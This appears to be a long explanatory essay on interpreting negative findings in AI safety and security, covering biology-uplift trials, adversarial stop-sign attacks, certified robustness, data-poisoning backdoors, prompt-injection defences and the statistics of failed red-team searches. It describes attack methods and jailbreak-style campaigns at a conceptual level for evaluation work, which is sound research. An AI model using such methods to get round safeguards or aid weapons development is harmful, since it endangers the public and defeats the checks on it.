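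Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect that exists, and it can be surprisingly low. Suppose that 5% of people can complete some task with the internet alone and 10% can with AI, so that AI doubles the number who succeed. A study puts 75 people in each group. On average, about 4 people will succeed without AI and 7 or 8 with it, but chance can easily shift both counts by a few people. The standard error of the difference between the two success rates is

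SE = √(0.05 × 0.95 / 75 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 75) ≈ 0.043

or 4.3 percentage points. The usual test calls a gap significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which is 8.4 points here. The true gap is only 5 points, so the study succeeds only when luck exaggerates it:

power ≈ Φ(0.05 / 0.043 − 1.96) ≈ 0.21

Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z. The study detects the doubling about one time in five. The other four times, its researchers truthfully report no significant difference, which a reader may take to mean that AI does not help. They would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling.

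Researchers can also address this problem without a bigger study. The 5% threshold limits false positives, but OpenAI pointed out that in risk assessment a false negative may do much more harm. If the researchers in the example tested only for an improvement and accepted a false alarm one time in ten, they would have a 45% chance of detecting the doubling with the same 150 people. They could also report the confidence interval first, which shows how large an effect is still compatible with the results.

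### From no evidence of danger to no proof of safety

Until 2025, developers could cite models' below-expert scores on written biology tests as partial evidence of safety. Then OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). A model that beats specialists on a test may still be of little use to a novice, but its developer can no longer cite low scores as evidence of safety.

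Anthropic had judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell well short of its threshold for concern, the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain, produce or deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In May 2025, it could not reach the same conclusion about Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the new model did clearly better on tests related to such weapons, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic had not determined that the model crossed the threshold, but it "could not rule out the need" for stronger protections and so applied them. It used other models to screen users' requests and Claude's answers, and it tightened security around the model's parameters. It reserved the right to remove the protections if further tests showed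 they were unnecessary.

That July, OpenAI similarly treated its ChatGPT agent as having high biological capability as a precaution, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

In 2024, RAND treated the lack of a significant difference as reassuring. Under the 2025 decisions, a developer needed positive evidence that a model fell short of the threshold, and an inconclusive study no longer counted in the model's favour. This approach makes more sense when studies have little statistical power, although a developer who follows it will sometimes restrict a harmless model.

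Brent and McKelvey reached a much more worrying conclusion than the 2024 study in a later RAND publication, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025). They questioned three models from 2024 and judged that the models gave accurate guidance through a demanding piece of laboratory work. They concluded that such models could already guide a motivated person to develop a biological weapon, and warned that flawed safety assessments were creating a false sense of security.

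Brent and McKelvey's findings are compatible with those of Mouton and colleagues, because the two publications concern different models and ask different questions. Mouton and colleagues compared people who had a model with people who had only the internet. Brent and McKelvey had no comparison group, and nobody carried out the model's instructions. A model can give accurate guidance without adding much to what a person could already find. OpenAI's study gives some support for this, since its researchers found dangerous information easier to find online than they had expected.

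### Novices at the bench

The 2024 studies tested only written answers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little or no laboratory experience did physical laboratory work. Active Site, a research organisation, ran the trial over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Earlier trials of hands-on work had at most ten participants or were short.

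Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 people to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI along with the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models, then 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that stood in for a difficult procedure in virology. Participants received safety training but no technical instruction. The main outcome was how many of them completed the three core tasks.

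| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.759 |
| The easiest core task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| The easiest core task, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The first row shows the null result that most people cite, which rests on four successes in one group and five in the other. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by about three quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half. The result in the last row is statistically significant on its own, but it excludes people who dropped out and is one of several comparisons, so it may partly reflect chance.

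The trial had much less power than Hong and colleagues had planned. They had expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and 75 people in each group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting such a large difference. The tasks turned out to be far harder. At the success rate they actually observed in the internet group, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, from 6.6% to roughly 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. (The 36% is higher than the 21% in the worked example partly because their test looked only for an improvement.)

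Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of some improvement was 85.5%. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the same people went through the steps in order and an early lead would show up many times.

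The upper end of that range is the most useful part of the result because it is evidence against the models of mid-2025 making novices several times more likely to succeed, though not against a modest benefit. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. METR reports that the result surprised most of them and led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of biological risk also moved closer together after people saw the result and each other's predictions. The forecasters expected that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely.

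### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

Many people attributed the null result to a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how gained from laboratory work that is hard to put into words. If novices fail because they lack it, better chatbots may not help them much. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which fits this explanation.

In November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, offered a different explanation. Their team, from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They looked at a planning step that people could do entirely on a computer, choosing the right materials from a list. The original analysis had recorded that 56 of the 77 people in the AI group requested the correct materials. Only 12 went on to complete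 the task, so most of the failures seemed to have happened during the lab work.

But many of the 56 had requested several items, only some of them correct. According to the notebooks, only 33 people used the right combination in their last attempt, and only 29 of those also chose a suitable method. So 12 of the 29 people who could have succeeded did so (41%), compared with 21% of the 56. The novices' lack of manual skill was less of an obstacle than the original figures suggested, and wrong advice from the models was more of one. But 41% may be too high as a measure of ordinary novices' skill, because people who got the planning right could also have been more careful in the lab.

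Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. They think a new trial might find more uplift. That is reasonable, but better advice on one planning step would raise the overall success rate only if novices could also do the steps that follow.

### What Anthropic says of its 2026 models

By September 2026, Anthropic had gone from being unable to rule out the danger to judging that it was real. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. That judgment is another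 negative finding, about a more demanding ability, and will need the same scrutiny as the earlier ones.

Anthropic has kept strong biology safeguards on the version that anyone can use. With the next release, in November, it invited biomedical organisations to apply for access to the less restricted Mythos (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). These safeguards also block legitimate science. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August because too many had stopped harmless requests, but still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

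Mouton and colleagues limited their 2024 finding to the models they tested, and nobody has shown that those models gave attackers substantial help. Whether the finding holds for current models remains contested. Anthropic's assessment conflicts with it, but that assessment is a developer's judgement about what its model could do. The largest bench trial so far, on models from mid-2025, found no significant increase in the number of novices who completed the core work.

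### Written answers, bench work or expert judgement

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Written tests are quick to repeat on each new model, and they can show large effects that a laboratory trial does not. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices without them. Ten people without a scientific background did the written and multiple-choice tasks, and 47 with scientific training and programming experience did the longer computer tasks. But answering correctly does not show that someone can complete the laboratory work, and OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that information alone is not enough to create a biological threat.

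A bench trial includes the physical work, but it measures a model together with the people using it. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the model, although pictures might have helped with troubleshooting. Participants could not study outside the sessions or ask anyone for help. A determined attacker would not accept these limits and would have longer than eight weeks, so the trial may have understated the danger. But Active Site also made the work easier by supplying an equipped laboratory and the materials, simplifying some of the tasks, and not requiring anyone to combine them into one continuous procedure. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

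Bench trials are also slow. This one took four people more than a year, though its $1.9 million cost was within the range for building major biology benchmarks. METR reports that developers launched four leading models while the trial was running. It proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether the faster written tests predict what people can do.

Expert judgement can cover things that no trial has tested, but experts disagree. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience at SecureBio. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak defence. A 2024 review co-written by Hooker, a researcher at the AI company Cohere, found existing studies of AI and biological risk immature and often speculative, and concluded that the models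 of the time posed no immediate risk. The forecasts for the Active Site trial are one of the few checks on expert judgement. In those forecasts, experts overestimated what novices could do both with and without AI.

All of these measures may miss how much AI helps an attacker who is not a novice. A trained biologist can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, so the same model could help them more. METR considers trials with teams of experts essential but much harder to run, because such teams are hard to recruit and success is hard to define when the work is new. AI agents might also lower the expertise a person needs. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* and found that agents could take the first steps in operating specialised biological software. They recommended further tests of whether agents can also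 do the design work.

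## Negative findings that held, and attacks seldom seen in use

The failures of chatbot defences, unlearning and watermarks are well known partly because refuting a claim makes a good paper. A researcher who spends three months failing to break a defence usually has little to publish. The security researcher Apruzzese (2022) asked a conference audience whether they had ever read a paper about an attack that was 3% effective.

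Suppose researchers try to break 60 published claims and succeed with 15. They publish all 15 successes but only 3 of the 45 failures. Someone who reads all the published results will count 15 broken claims in 18 attempts, a reversal rate of 83%, when the true rate was 25%. The count also leaves out claims that nobody tested, some of which may be false. A list of reversals can therefore show how negative findings get overturned, but it can't be used to estimate how likely that is for a new one.

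Published attacks may also look stronger than they are. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) points out that papers introducing new attacks on image classifiers show them beating earlier ones, but the comparisons use different settings and different numbers of calls to the model, which can unfairly favour one attack.

Researchers can better estimate how often such claims fail by choosing a set of claims first and reporting every result. Athalye and colleagues tested nine image defences this way in 2018 and got past seven. That rate applies to new, unproven defences at one conference, but the study also showed which approach survived.

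### Claims that held within their limits

Adversarial training was the one defence that held up, with 47% accuracy under attack. Stronger attacks have since lowered that kind of result by a few percentage points, whereas they cut the accuracy of many other defences to almost zero. The original claim was modest and covered only very small changes to each pixel. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) puts the extra computing for adversarial training at 100 to more than 1,000 times that of ordinary training.

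Certified robustness replaces the search for attacks with a proof. In a common version, randomised smoothing, a program adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the leading answer wins a share p of the copies, no change to the picture smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a bell curve with a share p of the area below it, and R is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. With σ at a quarter of the brightness range and p at 90%, R is about 0.32. On a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, an attacker could shift every value by about 1.5 levels out of 255, or a single value by about a third of the range, without changing the answer. The proof covers every attack of that size, including those nobody has invented, apart from a small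 chance that the program has misjudged p from its sample. It does not cover somebody who puts a sticker on the object.

Differential privacy limits what an attacker can learn about any one person from a model or a published statistic. If D and D′ are two datasets that differ only in one person's record, every possible output must satisfy

P(output | D) ≤ e^ε · P(output | D′)

so a small ε means that no single record matters much. Suppose a survey asks people whether they have used illegal drugs. Each person secretly tosses a coin, answers truthfully on heads, and on tails tosses again to pick yes or no at random. Users say yes 75% of the time and non-users 25%, a ratio of 3, so ε is about 1.1. Someone who thought it equally likely that Anna was a user or not can become at most 75% sure from her answer, however much computing they have. The survey can still estimate the total number of users.

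The guarantee weakens with repetition. If the survey asks Anna ten times, with new coin flips each time, the ratio can reach 3^10, or about 59,000. Differential privacy also does not hide facts that can be learned from everyone else's records. Raff and colleagues list the US Census Bureau, Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft among its successful users, but note that it reduces accuracy somewhat and only slows down someone who wants to steal a company's data.

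### What a proof can leave out

Spectre bypassed the proof for seL4, an operating-system core, by exploiting timing, and Böhme explains why that gap is hard to close. The seL4 team could rule out the behaviour Spectre exploits, in which a processor guesses which instructions come next and runs them early. They could also require that a secret never affect how often the processor finds data in its fast memory, which would deal with Meltdown, a related attack. But processors have many other shortcuts that affect timing, and future processors will have more. To recover the full guarantee, the team would have to define and exclude all of these shortcuts.

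Böhme also describes how Bognar and colleagues examined two secure-processor designs that came with formal proofs, identified nine assumptions behind the proofs, and found a way to exploit every one. Herley and van Oorschot (2017), in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, argue more generally that only observation can show how well a mathematical model fits the world. A proof is still useful because it lets reviewers concentrate on its assumptions instead of the whole system. For a certified image classifier, the main assumption is that an attacker will make only small changes to an image.

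### Stop signs seen from a moving car

Researchers have argued about that assumption most over road signs. In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues reported in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that altered stop signs would seldom fool a self-driving car, because the effect depended on the camera's position. They altered pictures of stop signs to fool YOLO, a detector (a program that finds and labels objects in a scene), then printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from two distances, equivalent to a few metres from a full-size sign.

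| Printed sign | Detected at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Altered in one gradient step | 57% | 29% |
| Altered in repeated gradient steps | 29% | 27% |
| Altered by a search for a small change | 34% | 33% |

The best attack cut detection by more than half at 0.5 metres, but none of the attacks had any effect at 1.5 metres. Lu and colleagues argued that a car captures images of a sign from many distances as it approaches, so its controller would make the right decision most of the time.

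The longer-range result is weaker than it looks. YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered signs at that distance, so an attack had few detections left to remove. Distance did not always weaken the attacks, either. Against a separate sign classifier, the one-step attack lowered recognition from 67% to 47% up close and from 30% to 7% further away. The larger problem was that each attack had been built for a single view, and nobody had tried to make one that worked from several. Lu and colleagues limited their conclusion to "current constructions" and asked whether better ones were possible, but their title left out that limit.

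Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, soon showed that they were. Their method looks for an altered object x′ that maximises

E[ log P(y | t(x′)) ] − λ · E[ d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

x is the original object, y is the wrong label the attacker wants, and t is a view with a randomly chosen angle, distance and lighting. E is the average over those views, d measures how different the two objects look, and λ sets how much that difference counts. At each step, the program samples some views and follows the average gradient. Attackers later used much the same method against defences that altered pictures at random.

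The team 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball with altered surface patterns and took 100 photographs of each from many viewpoints. A standard classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82% of the photographs and got it right in 2%. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59% and got it right in 10%.

These objects fooled a classifier, which only has to label a picture. In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* that a detector is harder to fool because it also has to find the sign, and it frames the sign slightly differently each time. Evtimov and colleagues had made stop signs with stickers and posters that fooled classifiers in video from a moving car, but they had cropped each frame to the sign first. Lu's team ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the same videos, and both found the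 altered signs about as well as real ones. The team wrote that nobody had shown detectors to be vulnerable, but they did not claim that detectors were immune.

Two months later, three of the four researchers contradicted their earlier finding in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). They averaged gradients over frames from 12 videos of a car approaching stop signs. The resulting patterns fooled Faster R-CNN when inserted digitally into new videos, and also worked on YOLO. When printed and stuck to a real sign, two of the three patterns worked only occasionally. The third, which was much more extreme, worked better, though the team thought the trees behind the sign might have helped.

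The July result still holds for the attacks tested. The broader hope that distance and angle would protect a car lasted about five months, although fooling a detector on the road still required large, visible changes.

### Signs tested on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs could consistently fool one commercial car's sign-recognition system in real driving. That showed the attack was possible on a product, but it didn't show how many products were vulnerable.

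*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published attacks on four car models from leading brands, using patterns built on public models to try to hide stop signs and speed limit signs. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, though some attacks were 100% reliable against a particular function of a particular car. Poor replication probably doesn't explain the low rate, because the team's versions did about as well as the originals, or better, under the original test conditions.

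A more likely reason is that these cars remember. Once the system recognises a sign, it keeps the sign in memory until the car has passed it. Someone who wants to hide a sign therefore has to fool the system at every moment when it could recognise the sign, while someone who wants it to see a fake sign has to succeed only once. If each of n moments gives an attack an independent chance p of working, the chances of success are

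hiding a sign: p^n
faking a sign: 1 − (1 − p)^n

With 20 moments, an attack that hides a sign 90% of the time at each moment succeeds overall only 12% of the time, while an attack that fakes a sign 10% of the time at each moment succeeds 88% of the time. Real moments are not independent, so these figures only illustrate the difference. In Wang's analysis, some hiding attacks that appeared to succeed about 50% to 90% of the time succeeded at most 6.6% of the time once memory was taken into account, even when the attacker had full access to the model.

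Lu and colleagues were partly right in 2017 that seeing a sign repeatedly would protect a car from attacks that hide it, but the car's memory of signs it has detected also makes fake signs more dangerous.

### What attackers do instead

An attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign has easier options than making an adversarial example. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) suggests covering the sign with a bag or knocking it down. Signs also blow over in the wind, so designers of self-driving cars have to prepare for missing signs anyway.

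People who interfere with driverless cars have used simple methods. In Denver in autumn 2026, a man trapped Waymo's robotaxis with traffic cones, which the cars treat as no-go zones, and threw eggs at the cars (Tangermann, 2026, *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*). Police attributed about 30 eggings to him (Stumpf, *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*). Trapping the cars with cones exploits a weakness in how they interpret their surroundings, but it requires no knowledge of machine learning.

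Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that attackers usually rely on simpler methods than computing gradients. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no real incident caused by an adversarial example. They also obtained about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 that had left a security company's detector uncertain. Most were unlike anything in its training data. The team examined a small subset of the rest and found tricks known for decades. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the teams that finished first and third relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

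The phishing sample contains only pages the detector was unsure about, so a page that fooled the detector completely would not be in it. Apruzzese and colleagues are rightly cautious about whether real attackers compute gradients: "We cannot prove it (yet)."

Newer evidence mostly agrees with theirs but adds only limited support. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) found 12 real-world attacks in the same database that were missing from MITRE ATLAS, a widely used catalogue of attacks on AI. The example it describes in detail, a political operation in India, involved taking over inactive WhatsApp accounts. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that nobody has concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to avoid detection, but cites the Apruzzese paper rather than a new search.

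Raff and colleagues reviewed eight supposedly real-world attacks, mostly from MITRE ATLAS. In several, the attacker had an easier way to reach the same goal or no clear reason to attack. An attack on the Cylance antivirus program was more worrying. Researchers reverse-engineered the product, found text it associated with safe files, and added that text to malicious ones. Raff and colleagues consider robust machine learning one of the few workable remedies for this attack, because anyone can buy the program and study it at home.

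The lack of recorded attacks is only moderate evidence that attackers avoid these methods. Victims can't report attacks they never notice, and few people profit from making a car miss a sign. Attackers do put in the effort when there is money to be made. Böhme notes that for several years, a large market for iPhone jailbreaks led people to break each new model within a few weeks. The AI-assisted attacks of autumn 2026 also relied on known weaknesses, but AI agents could make difficult methods easy enough to be a practical alternative to simple ones.

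Judgements about what attackers will bother to do can also depend on a negative finding that is later overturned. Raff and colleagues rated data poisoning as unrealistic, partly because an attacker who has to alter a lot of data could put the effort to better use elsewhere. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to create a simple backdoor.

### Precautions that nobody can argue away

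If attacks are rare, a defender might reasonably ask which precautions are unnecessary. Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that observation can never answer this. A precaution is necessary if every secure system has it, so refuting a claim of necessity would require finding a secure system without the precaution. But nobody can observe that a system is secure, only that it has not failed yet. Herley had used a six-letter password at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble, but that does not refute the claim that such passwords are unsafe.

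As a result, a new attack can justify adding a precaution, but no period without attacks, however long, can justify removing one, so the list grows until nobody can follow it. Herley gives the example of a person with 100 accounts who follows the advice to use a different random password for each. Even at 40 bits per password, they would have to memorise the equivalent of the first 1,362 digits of pi.

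Claiming only that a precaution helps does not solve the problem. If people who use it suffer as many attacks as people who don't, its supporters can reply that it matters only in an emergency, as a lifeboat does, that attackers found an easier way in, or that the attack is too rare for the comparison to detect a difference. The argument is hard to settle because each of these replies is sometimes correct.

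The best answer is to attach conditions to the claim, as Herley himself recommends. In the IEEE interview *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime's Impact and Cybersecurity's Effectiveness* (2017), he advises people to describe what evidence would convince them that they were wrong. Observation can count against a precaution, because researchers can attack an AI system with and without a defence rather than wait for a real attack. In the competition run by Nasr and colleagues, MELON greatly reduced the share of successful attacks on one model, while Spotlighting failed to reduce it on another. A developer could drop Spotlighting from that second model on this evidence.

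A test like this shows what happens if somebody attacks, not how often anybody will. For that, a defender needs an estimate of frequency and cost. Raff and colleagues offer a simple rule for deciding whether to replace an ordinary model with a robust one. Suppose the ordinary model is right a share A of the time and a share p of its inputs are attacks, all of which succeed. If the robust model resists every attack and both kinds of error cost the same, the switch is worthwhile only if it lowers ordinary accuracy by less than

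z = A · p

With 95% accuracy and attacks in 1% of inputs, it is worth giving up at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy for robustness. This limit is very sensitive to the assumed harm of an attack. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the same reasoning justifies giving up almost 9 points. The rule also leaves out training costs, which make robust models less attractive. But a defender can audit a random sample of inputs to estimate the share that are attacks, and change the decision when that share changes.

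## How much a failed search should lower the estimate of a threat

Auditing a sample of inputs can show how common known attacks are, but not whether an untried attack exists. A successful search for new attacks shows that one does. If the search fails, a defender can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much to lower their estimate of the probability that one exists.

Let p be the probability, before the search, that an attack exists under the stated threat model. Let w be the probability that the search would find an attack if there is one. A search can come back empty because an attack exists and the searchers missed it, which has probability p(1 − w), or because there is nothing to find, which has probability 1 − p. After a failed search, the probability that an attack exists is therefore

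q = p(1 − w) / (p(1 − w) + 1 − p)

Suppose the bank's head of security starts out 90% sure that some message will extract an address. Let w be the testers' chance of finding such a message if one exists. If w was 11.1%, their failure should lower herestimate from 90% to 89%. If w was 90%, it should lower the estimate to 47%. The arithmetic is easier in odds, because a failed search multiplies the odds by 1 − w. Odds of 9 to 1 become 8 to 1 when w is 11.1% and 0.9 to 1 when w is 90%. The table gives the resulting probability for other values.

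| Probability before the search | w = 11.1% | w = 50% | w = 90% | w = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89% | 82% | 47% | 8% |
| 50% | 47% | 33% | 9% | 1% |
| 10% | 9% | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |

The testers' two weeks and 2,000 messages affect the result only through w. Another month spent on messages that could never work would change nothing. (In a trial with human participants, the corresponding quantity is statistical power.)

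### A search for beacons that made no sound

Search planners have long used this calculation to look for lost ships and aircraft, and one of their cases shows how w can be wrong. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009. After two years of failed searches, French investigators asked a team of analysts to map where the wreck was most likely to be. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes the work.

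In one of the failed searches, two ships listened for the beacons attached to the flight recorders. The analysts gave the sensors a 90% chance of detecting a working beacon within 1,730 metres, and each beacon an 80% chance of surviving the crash. If the two beacons survived or failed independently, the ships had a 92% chance of detecting at least one. If they survived or failed together, the chance was 72%. The analysts gave more weight to the second case and settled on 77%. They then took the probability that the wreck was in each place the ships had covered and multiplied it by 0.23, the chance that the ships would have missed both beacons.

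The wreck was in one of those places. Both beacons had apparently failed, and the one that investigators recovered gave no signal even with a charged battery. The analysts had doubted the beacons enough to draw a second map that assumed both had failed, and the wreck lay in a high-probability area of that map. A new sonar search found it within a week. *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) points out that planners who ruled out the area because ships had already searched it would not have found the wreck.

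Listening for longer would not have helped. The 77% figure was reasonable and based partly on how beacons had performed in earlier crashes, but most of the remaining 23% was the chance that the method could not work at all.

### Estimating the power of a search

Unlike the beacon search, the sonar searches had a positive control. The sonar picked up objects as small as oil drums on the seabed, which confirmed that it was working. Because the drums were harder to spot than the wreck, a sonar that could find them was unlikely to miss it. Stone and colleagues gave the sonar a 90% chance of detecting a field of debris.

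An evaluator can do the same by planting weaknesses in a copy of the system, or collecting cases with known solutions, and counting how many the search finds. The 11.1% in the bank example is the better text attack's score on the known-solution tests that Carlini and colleagues built. The tests used a model that was easier to attack than the target chatbot, so the attack's real chance against the chatbot may have been even lower. But it may also have been higher, because the rare continuations in the tests could be harder to produce than an ordinary jailbreak.

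Researchers can now build controls on a much larger scale. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods of finding rare behaviour in a language model. It uses a billion responses from a small open model, 50 million to each of 20 prompts, labelled for seven behaviours such as using a profane word or a Chinese character. Researchers therefore know how often each behaviour occurs in those responses and what it looks like. However, the model is small, and a simple text-matching rule can recognise these behaviours, whereas harmful advice is much harder to recognise.

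A handful of controls gives only a rough estimate of w. If a search finds 9 of 10 planted weaknesses, the estimate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 99.7%. If we were 90% confident that an attack exists, a failed search would lower that confidence to 80% if w is at the low end of the interval and to about 2% if w is at the high end.

A larger problem is that controls tend to be too easy. The people who plant weaknesses and the testers who look for them both rely on kinds they already know, often from the same published list. If the developer has already fixed everything on that list, any attack that still works must exploit some other kind of weakness, and a perfect score on the controls is almost no evidence that testers would find it.

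The same effect makes repeated searches less valuable than they look. Suppose that an attack, if there is one, is equally likely to be easy or hard to find, and that a search finds 95% of easy attacks and 5% of hard ones. The first search then has a 50% chance of finding an attack that exists (w = 50%). If it fails, any attack that exists is 95% likely to be a hard one, so w for a second search of the same kind is only 9.5%. If the estimate that an attack exists starts at 90%, the first failure lowers it to 82% and the second to 80%. Treating the two searches as independent would wrongly lower it to 69%. Hiring testers with different methods would be more useful than hiring the first ones again.

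### What a run of failures says about the success rate

Sometimes the question is how often an attack works, because with enough tries even a very low rate is dangerous. If each try succeeds independently with probability r, then n tries all fail with probability (1 − r)^n. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for r gives roughly

r = 3/n

After n failures and no successes, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, because surgeons were reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications as if the risk were zero. They give the rule for n above 30.

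For the bank's 2,000 messages, the limit is 0.15%. With 3,000 messages it would be 0.1%, which sounds reassuring, but an attacker who can make 1,000 tries at that rate succeeds with probability

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

If the success rate per try were at the 95% upper limit, an attacker who made 3,000 tries, as many as the testers, would succeed at least once 95% of the time. This holds for a test of any size, because the limit is defined as the rate at which all the testers' tries would fail only 5% of the time. To be 95% confident that an attacker with 1,000 tries has at most a 5% chance of succeeding, the testers would need about 58,000 failures in a row.

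The upper limit is not a best guess, and using it as one can make a danger look smaller, even though the limit seems cautious. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives the example of a newborn girl who was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct negatives. By the rule of three, the test's false-positive rate was at most 0.023%, and using that figure gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder. Using a best estimate of the false-positive rate, which drew on what experts knew about the test, raised her chance to 5.3%.

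For the bank, the upper limit overstates the attacker's chance. If every success rate seemed equally likely beforehand, averaging over the rates that 3,000 failures leave open gives the attacker with 1,000 tries about a 25% chance. Another standard starting assumption, which gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1, gives about 13%. Winkler and colleagues warn that when a test has produced no successes, supposedly neutral assumptions lead to quite different answers.

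*The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) identifies another mistake: reading the rule to mean that the next n tries will produce at most three successes. If the rate is 3/n, they will produce three on average, and more than three about 35% of the time.

A test that finds no failures is also much stronger evidence against common failures than against rare ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers a model that never misbehaves on 520 harmful prompts. This result cuts the odds that the model's failure rate is 1% rather than 0.5% about fourteenfold, but it cuts the odds that the rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% by only 23%. For any rate below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 prompts without a failure cannot halve the odds of that rate relative to one half as high.

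### Attackers who learn from each try

The rule of three assumes that every try has the same chance of success and that no try affects the next. A program that resends random variations of a message fits these assumptions fairly well, but a person doesn't, because a person can learn from each refusal. If the assistant refuses a message because it contains the word "address", for example, the person can ask where to send a parcel instead.

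Even slow learning can make an attacker much more likely to succeed. If the chance of success starts at 0.1% per try and grows by 1% of its current value after each failure, it is still only about 2% after 300 tries. But the attacker has about an 85% chance of succeeding within those 300 tries, compared with 26% if there were no learning.

If the testers adapt too, their 2,000 messages are not independent trials, and the rule of three does not apply. Counting each tester's two-week campaign as one trial would be more accurate. Two failed campaigns put the upper limit on a campaign's success rate at 78%, which is too high to be useful, so the evidence has to come from how good the campaigns were. Kaur illustrates this with invented figures. If a campaign would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, one failed campaign provides as much evidence as about 4,400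 clean prompts from a fixed list aimed at a 0.1% failure rate. If it would break both 90% of the time, a failed campaign provides no evidence. A campaign's high success rate elsewhere therefore makes its failure informative only if the campaign also separates safe models from unsafe ones.

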